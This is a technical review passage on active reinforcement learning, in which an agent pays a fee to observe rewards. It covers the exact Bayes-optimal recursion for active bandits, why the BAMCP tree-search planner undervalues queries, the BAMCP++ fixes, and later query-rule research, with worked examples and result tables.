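When Callaway and colleagues learned the weights by trial and error, the program's average score in the prediction problem was at most 5.19% below optimal. They then tested the program in two harder settings. In one, it took up to 24 samples before choosing among two to five success-or-failure arms. In the other, it planned a route through a branching tree where the reward at each point was equally likely to be −1 or 1, and it could reveal any of these rewards in exchange for a deduction from its score. The scores in both settings are averages after the deductions for observations, and the route scores are also divided by the height of the tree.

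| Rule | Choice among arms | Route through a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow to calculate for larger trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not reported |
| Observe as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

When choosing among arms, the learned mixture did almost as well as the blinkered policy, which was slightly better only when the penalty for sampling was very small. The deep Q-network, a general-purpose neural network that had to learn from experience when to sample, did worse than the one-step rule despite training on more than 200,000 simulated problems. The mixture had only a few weights to learn and usually found good values for them within 10,000 problems.

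The mixture had an advantage on the trees because rewards on a route can be complementary. Callaway and colleagues had to adapt the original blinkered policy because it requires each observation to affect only one option, while a reward near the start of a tree affects every route that passes through it. On trees small enough to solve exactly, the mixture achieved 98.4% of the optimal score.

In these tests, as in those of Hay and colleagues, only the final choice earns a reward. An agent that learns such weights for an active bandit would have to add the lost reward to the cost and multiply the values by the number of later rounds.

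The mixture also takes time to compute. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, so in large problems the program has to estimate it from random samples. In a simulated emergency, where a manager uses weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate, choosing the next simulation took about 1 millisecond for 10 cities and 3 milliseconds for 30. That is negligible when each simulation takes at least a quarter of an hour, but it would matter if the simulations also took only milliseconds.

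Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, makes the same point about planning in general. A program that chooses its computations perfectly may do worse than one that doesn't plan them at all, because choosing them also takes computation. Some planning can still beat both extremes. In active reinforcement learning, how much planning is worthwhile depends on what the query fee pays for. If a query takes a doctor's time and costs £5,000, an agent can reasonably do a lot of calculation before deciding whether to make it.

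## Does planning over all future queries solve the problem?

Planning over all future queries solves the problem in principle. An agent that considers every query it could make later, and what it would do after each result, values the first observation partly for the later observations that the first makes worthwhile. A computer can do this calculation exactly for a bandit with one or two unknown arms. In larger problems, a planner has to sample possible futures, and a planner that samples them badly can be more short-sighted than a one-step rule.

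### The exact calculation

Let W(b, k) be the highest total the agent can expect when its beliefs are b and k rounds remain. As before, μᵢ is the mean of arm i and μ* is the highest mean. For success-or-failure rewards,

W(b, k) = max{ kμ*, max over i of [μᵢ − c + μᵢW(b after a success on i, k − 1) + (1 − μᵢ)W(b after a failure on i, k − 1)] },

and W is zero when no rounds remain. The first term, kμ*, is what the agent expects if it commits to the best-looking arm for the remaining rounds. The expression in square brackets is what it expects if it plays arm i, pays to see the reward and then carries on in the best possible way. The formula needs no option for postponing a query, because the agent loses nothing by making all its queries first. The blinkered policy uses a recursion of the same form but plans for one arm at a time, whereas this one lets the agent switch arms between queries.

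Take the 0.7 bandit again, with 1,000 rounds, a fee of 1 and at most two queries, and start from the end. After one success, the second arm has a Beta(2,1) belief with mean 2/3, and 999 rounds remain. Committing to the safe arm earns 699.3. If the agent queries again, it expects 2/3 − 1 from this round. It then has a 2/3 chance of a second success, which would let it earn 0.75 in each of the last 998 rounds, or 748.5. Otherwise it returns to the safe arm and earns 698.6. Querying is therefore worth

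(2/3 − 1) + (2/3 × 748.5) + (1/3 × 698.6) = 731.5.

After one failure, a success would raise the second arm's mean only to 1/2, so the agent commits to the safe arm and expects 699.3.

At the start, committing is worth 700. The first query is worth

(0.5 − 1) + (0.5 × 731.5) + (0.5 × 699.3) = 714.9,

so the agent should pay. If it could not make a second query, the 731.5 would fall to 699.3 and the first query would be worth only 698.8. The first query is worth buying only because the second may follow.

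The same method gives the value of the first query when the agent may make more of them.

| Most queries allowed | Value of making the first query | Gain over never querying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 698.8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 714.9 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 722.9 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 724.3 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 725.2 | 25.2 |

An agent limited to five queries already gains more than the 24.8 from the best fixed batch of six, because it can stop after an early failure.

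### How quickly the calculation grows

The number of beliefs grows with the horizon n roughly as n^(2K), because the agent keeps two counts, successes and failures, for each of the K arms. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the computation by about 4 with one unknown arm, 16 with two and 4,096 with six.

*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) counts (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 possible beliefs for up to N observations of one unknown arm with a known alternative. For 1,000 observations, that is about 500,000 beliefs, which a computer can handle easily. The number rises to about 42 billion with two unknown arms and about 1.4 quadrillion with three. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports that a computer with 32 GB of memory could store the best action for every belief about two unknown arms up to a horizon of 1,440. That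 result is for an ordinary bandit, but an active bandit has the same beliefs and only adds an option to stop.

Ordinary bandits, where the agent sees the reward of every pull, have ways around this growth. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the Gittins index efficiently solves the infinite-horizon discounted version by scoring each arm separately. But Krueger and colleagues rule out separate scores for active bandits, where the best choice between two arms can depend on a third. *Continuous-in-time Limit for Bayesian Bandits* (Zhu, Izzo and Ying, 2022) approximates the Bayes-optimal policy with a differential equation, so computation doesn't increase with the horizon, but this work also deals with ordinary bandits.

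### How a tree search values a query

A planner can also sample possible futures instead of listing them all. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced such a method, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), for agents that are unsure which state each action will lead to. Schulze and Evans adapted it to active reinforcement learning by adding uncertainty about rewards and giving the agent two versions of every action, one with a query and one without.

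Before each real action, BAMCP simulates many possible futures and records them in a tree. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The planner draws one complete environment from the agent's current beliefs and keeps it for the whole simulation.
2. It moves down the tree. At each point it picks the action with the highest average return so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. An action with a query loses c and leads to a separate branch for each reward the agent might see. An action without a query earns the reward, but the tree does not branch on it.
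3. When it reaches a point that no earlier simulation has reached, it adds that point to the tree. A simple rule, the rollout policy, then plays to the end without making any queries.
4. It uses the total return to update the average for every action it took inside the tree.

After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree.

The planner does not recalculate the agent's beliefs during a simulation, because simulations reach a branch more often in environments where that branch's outcome is more likely. If the agent has a Beta(1,1) belief about an arm, an environment with a success rate of 0.9 enters the "success" branch three times as often as one with a rate of 0.3. The average success rate across the simulations in that branch is therefore 2/3, the mean the agent would calculate after seeing one success. Guez and colleagues found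 that avoiding these calculations saved a lot of time.

They also proved that BAMCP's estimates approach the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows without limit. The bonus makes the planner keep returning to every branch, so it eventually finds the best continuation after each query. The proof doesn't establish how many simulations an agent needs before it recognises that a particular query is worthwhile.

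### Why a query can look like a pure loss

The value of a query depends on how the agent acts on the result. In BAMCP, the rollout policy chooses the agent's actions in any part of the future that the tree doesn't yet cover. That policy is a Q-learner trained only on rewards the agent has seen in the real environment, so it learns nothing from the simulated query. Schulze and Evans note that even if a simulated arm gives a large reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is just as likely to choose the other arm.

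The main bandit test shows the effect. It has two arms, a query fee of 0.5 and a Beta(0.5,0.5) belief about each arm, so both start with a mean of 0.5. A success raises an arm's mean to 0.75 and a failure lowers it to 0.25. Over 15 rounds, an agent that never queries expects 7.5 successes. If it queries once and then plays the arm with the higher mean, it expects 0.625 in each of the other 14 rounds, for a net total of 8.75. But if the simulated play after the query picks arms at random, the estimated total is only 7, so querying appears to lose 0.5, the amount of the fee.

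This creates what Schulze and Evans call a vicious circle. The rollout policy can improve only if the agent makes real queries. But the agent makes real queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, which they don't do until the rollout policy can use their results.

Looking one query ahead is enough to fix the problem in this example. The online knowledge gradient values the first observation at 14 × 0.125 = 1.75, well above the fee, and would query at any horizon of six or more. So BAMCP can miss a query that a one-step rule would make.

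Better simulated play alone would not make the planner query in the 0.7 bandit. Suppose the tree contains only the first query, and the rollout policy always chooses the best arm given the result but never queries. The planner would value the first query at 698.8, as a one-step rule does, and would not make it. To reach 714.9, the tree has to include a second query after a success. A planner whose rollouts never query can therefore plan only as many queries ahead as its tree is deep.

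Postponing a query by one round also makes little difference to the return. In the 15-round example, an agent committed to one query loses only 0.125 by making it in the second round instead of the first. The planner has to detect this difference among noisy returns. If it plays at random, the total from 15 rounds has a standard deviation of about 4, mostly because the sampled environments differ so much. If the planner decides to wait, it faces nearly the same comparison in the next round, so it can keep postponing the query until querying is no longer worthwhile.

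### Two changes to the planner

Schulze and Evans made two changes to BAMCP and called the result BAMCP++.

With delayed tree expansion, the planner runs several rollouts from a new point before it starts choosing among the actions there. Averaging 100 rollouts would reduce the standard deviation in the example from about 4 to about 0.4, so the planner would be less likely to neglect a query because of a few unlucky simulations. Averaging wouldn't help if every rollout ignored what the query revealed.

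The other change, episodic rollouts, addresses that problem. At the start of each simulation, the planner copies the Q-learner trained on real rewards. After each simulated query, the copy learns from the simulated reward. It then selects actions for the rest of the simulation, choosing those with higher estimates more often. If a simulated query shows a success, the copy becomes more likely to play that arm, so the simulation begins to reflect the query's benefit. The planner discards the copy before the next simulation, so simulated rewards don't affect the agent's real estimates.

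These rollouts take longer to run, and the copy still sometimes chooses an action that looks worse. The guarantee for unlimited simulations still holds, because the tree eventually covers every possible future and the rollout policy no longer affects the result.

### What happened in the two-arm test

Schulze and Evans ran the bandit with true success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, for horizons of up to 40 rounds, with 100 runs each. Both planners used 200,000 simulations per decision. They compared the planners' results with the reward of an agent that already knew the better arm, minus the fees for up to three queries.

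For horizons above 15, BAMCP++ came close to that standard, while BAMCP earned little more than an agent that chose arms at random. In separate tests of when the planners queried, BAMCP almost never queried at a horizon of 30 and had only a low probability of querying at 50. According to Schulze and Evans, the Bayes-optimal agent would have queried in each of the first few rounds at both horizons.

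By a simple calculation, a one-step rule would have beaten BAMCP in this test, even though BAMCP in theory considers every future query. With these beliefs, the one-step rule stops after one query because one more result could at best produce a tie between the arms. It still settles on the better arm 80% of the time. Over 30 rounds it would earn about 19.7 on average, compared with 15 for random choice and 22.5 for an agent that knew the better arm but paid for three queries.

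BAMCP++ also had trouble at short horizons. With 15 rounds, the agent should have queried, but after 100,000 simulations BAMCP++ still ranked the first query below not querying. Schulze and Evans explain that most simulated futures that begin with a query turn out badly, because the agent recovers the fee only if it plays well afterwards. BAMCP++ averages the returns from all its simulations, so the influence of the badly played ones fades slowly.

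They did not compare the planners with the Bayes-optimal policy, which they describe as hard to compute, but computing it would have been feasible here. Two arms and 15 rounds give fewer than 4,000 distinct beliefs, and even 40 rounds give only about 136,000. The tree is much larger because it treats each order of events as a separate history. Each round has six possible outcomes (for each arm, two if its reward is queried and one if it is not), so 15 rounds produce about 470 billion histories. In small bandits, the exact recursion is more accurate than simulation and takes much less computation.

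BAMCP can also struggle in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent observes rewards without querying them. Schulze and Evans tested it in the Double-Loop, where an agent chooses between two loops and has to travel all the way round the better one to collect its reward. BAMCP did very well when each loop had four steps, but its performance dropped rapidly in longer loops, until it was no better than a simple Q-learner. Exploring a loop that currently looks worse is useful only if the agent will go round it many times if it turns out to be better, and BAMCP's simulations rarely included such consistent play.

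### Larger environments

Schulze and Evans next tested BAMCP++ in the fork environments, where only some rewards can affect the agent's choice. In a Late Fork with three states, the planner came close to the maximum return when it had more than 17 episodes. With 20 episodes, it never queried the unavoidable actions and sometimes queried at the fork. It identified the irrelevant rewards without a special rule for doing so.

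They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler Q-learning agents. One used a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. The other, First-N, queried the reward the first N times it took each action in each state. The environments included 25 random ones, each with five states and three actions per state. The query fee was 0.5 throughout. The table shows average returns after fees.

| Environment | Episodes | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost |
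|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | – | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 30 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 50 | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 30 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 50 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, size 4 | 30 | 25.9 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, size 4 | 50 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 40.1 |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 30 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
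| Early Fork, size 5 | 50 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

In the random environments, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, so it probably chose its queries better. It also had an advantage because its prior was the distribution used to generate the environments. First-N benefited somewhat too, since Schulze and Evans chose N using environments from that distribution. They had to tune the mind-changing cost heuristic separately for each type of environment, because with fixed settings it queried far too much.

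In the fork environments, BAMCP++ had the highest average in all four tests with 30 episodes, and First-N had the highest in all four with 50. The largest gap was in the bigger Early Fork with 50 episodes. An agent could earn at most 1 per episode there. BAMCP++ fell from 79% of that maximum with 30 episodes to 66% with 50, while First-N rose from 79% to 86%.

A longer horizon helps First-N, which makes a limited number of queries and then has more episodes in which to use the results. It also makes information more valuable for BAMCP++, but makes that value harder to calculate. With fifty episodes of five steps each, the planner had 250 steps to look through, but still only 200,000 simulations per decision.

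First-N did well partly because of the tests chosen. All rewards were either 0 or 1, so no action was much noisier than the others, and the best two actions were rarely close in value. Schulze and Evans point out that if some rewards had a variance of 1 and others a variance of 1,000, a good agent would need to query some actions many more times than others. A fixed N would then query the precise rewards too often or the noisy ones too rarely.

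### Later planners and learned query rules

Later work has tested several planners and query rules, but mostly on problems where the agent pays a fee to learn something other than a reward. The planner closest to BAMCP++ is in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023). In each round, the agent either pulls an arm or asks one of several teachers which of two items is better. When it pulls an arm, it sees which item it receives but not how much the item is worth. Some teachers are more reliable than others, and they may charge different fees.

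Like BAMCP, the planner uses tree search over the agent's beliefs. Freedman and colleagues compared three ways of playing out the rest of each simulation: random actions, random arms, and the arm that looks best under the simulated agent's current beliefs. Choosing the best-looking arm produced the highest reward across 25 runs on each of 20 problems. This supports Schulze and Evans's diagnosis, since the only difference was whether the simulated play used what the agent had learned.

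With that rollout rule, the planner earned more than agents that asked questions at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 rounds and then committed to an arm. In that comparison, asking a teacher used up a round but carried no fee. When Freedman and colleagues added fees and increased them in another experiment, the planner asked less often, took longer to identify the best arm and earned slightly less.

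The planner did less well in a simulated vaccine trial, where the "teachers" were medical tests. An agent that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the cost of testing, and emphasise that only their planner both earned a high reward and identified the best vaccine. But the planner's stated objective was total reward. Each test carried a fee of at most 0.31 and used up a round in which a randomly chosen vaccine would have earned about 6, so most of the loss came from the missed rounds. The result doesn't prove that the planner tested too much, because even a Bayes-optimal planner could lose to random choice in one particular trial. However, the trial had five times as many possible states as the earlier problems, which made good planning harder.

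Kazemipour and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that, in some environments, can switch on a monitor that reveals rewards but deducts 0.2 from the agent's reward at every step. The agent spends some episodes trying to see rewards it has never seen and the others trying to earn as much as possible. It outperformed the previous best method, from Parisi and colleagues, in 43 of 48 environments and matched it in the other five.

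This agent builds a model of the environment and plans within it, but it does not calculate whether seeing a reward would be worth the deduction. The number of episodes it devotes to looking grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, at a rate that Kazemipour and colleagues tuned by hand for each environment. They measured returns in test episodes with exploration switched off, so the scores reflect the quality of the learned policy but not the reward lost while learning it. They describe deciding when to stop looking as essentially an optimal stopping problem, and suggest that solving it better could improve their method.

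An agent can also reduce its need for queries by predicting the rewards it hasn't seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a model to do this and achieved near-optimal behaviour in environments where some rewards are never visible. But the model sometimes overgeneralised and predicted the wrong rewards, so the agent behaved badly. An agent that relied on such predictions could skip the queries that would have corrected them.

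Other recent systems learn or choose when to ask, but do not have to pay to see their rewards:

- In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a simulated clinician pays 0.03 for each question about a patient before choosing a treatment or diagnosis. The questions reveal symptoms and other findings.
- *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits how often a robot can ask a human for help. An agent that never asks still receives the ordinary reward, so it can learn without querying.
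- *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers agents that pay to see the state of the environment. It can represent each action in two versions, with and without an observation, much as Schulze and Evans do for rewards.
- *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops BAMCP for agents that learn from stored data.

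Success in these settings may not carry over to active reinforcement learning. The clinical system's designers can score every simulated case, so a policy can learn from many patients whether an extra question tends to improve the final decision. In active reinforcement learning, the agent would have to accept a penalty for querying the reward to find out whether its decision was good.
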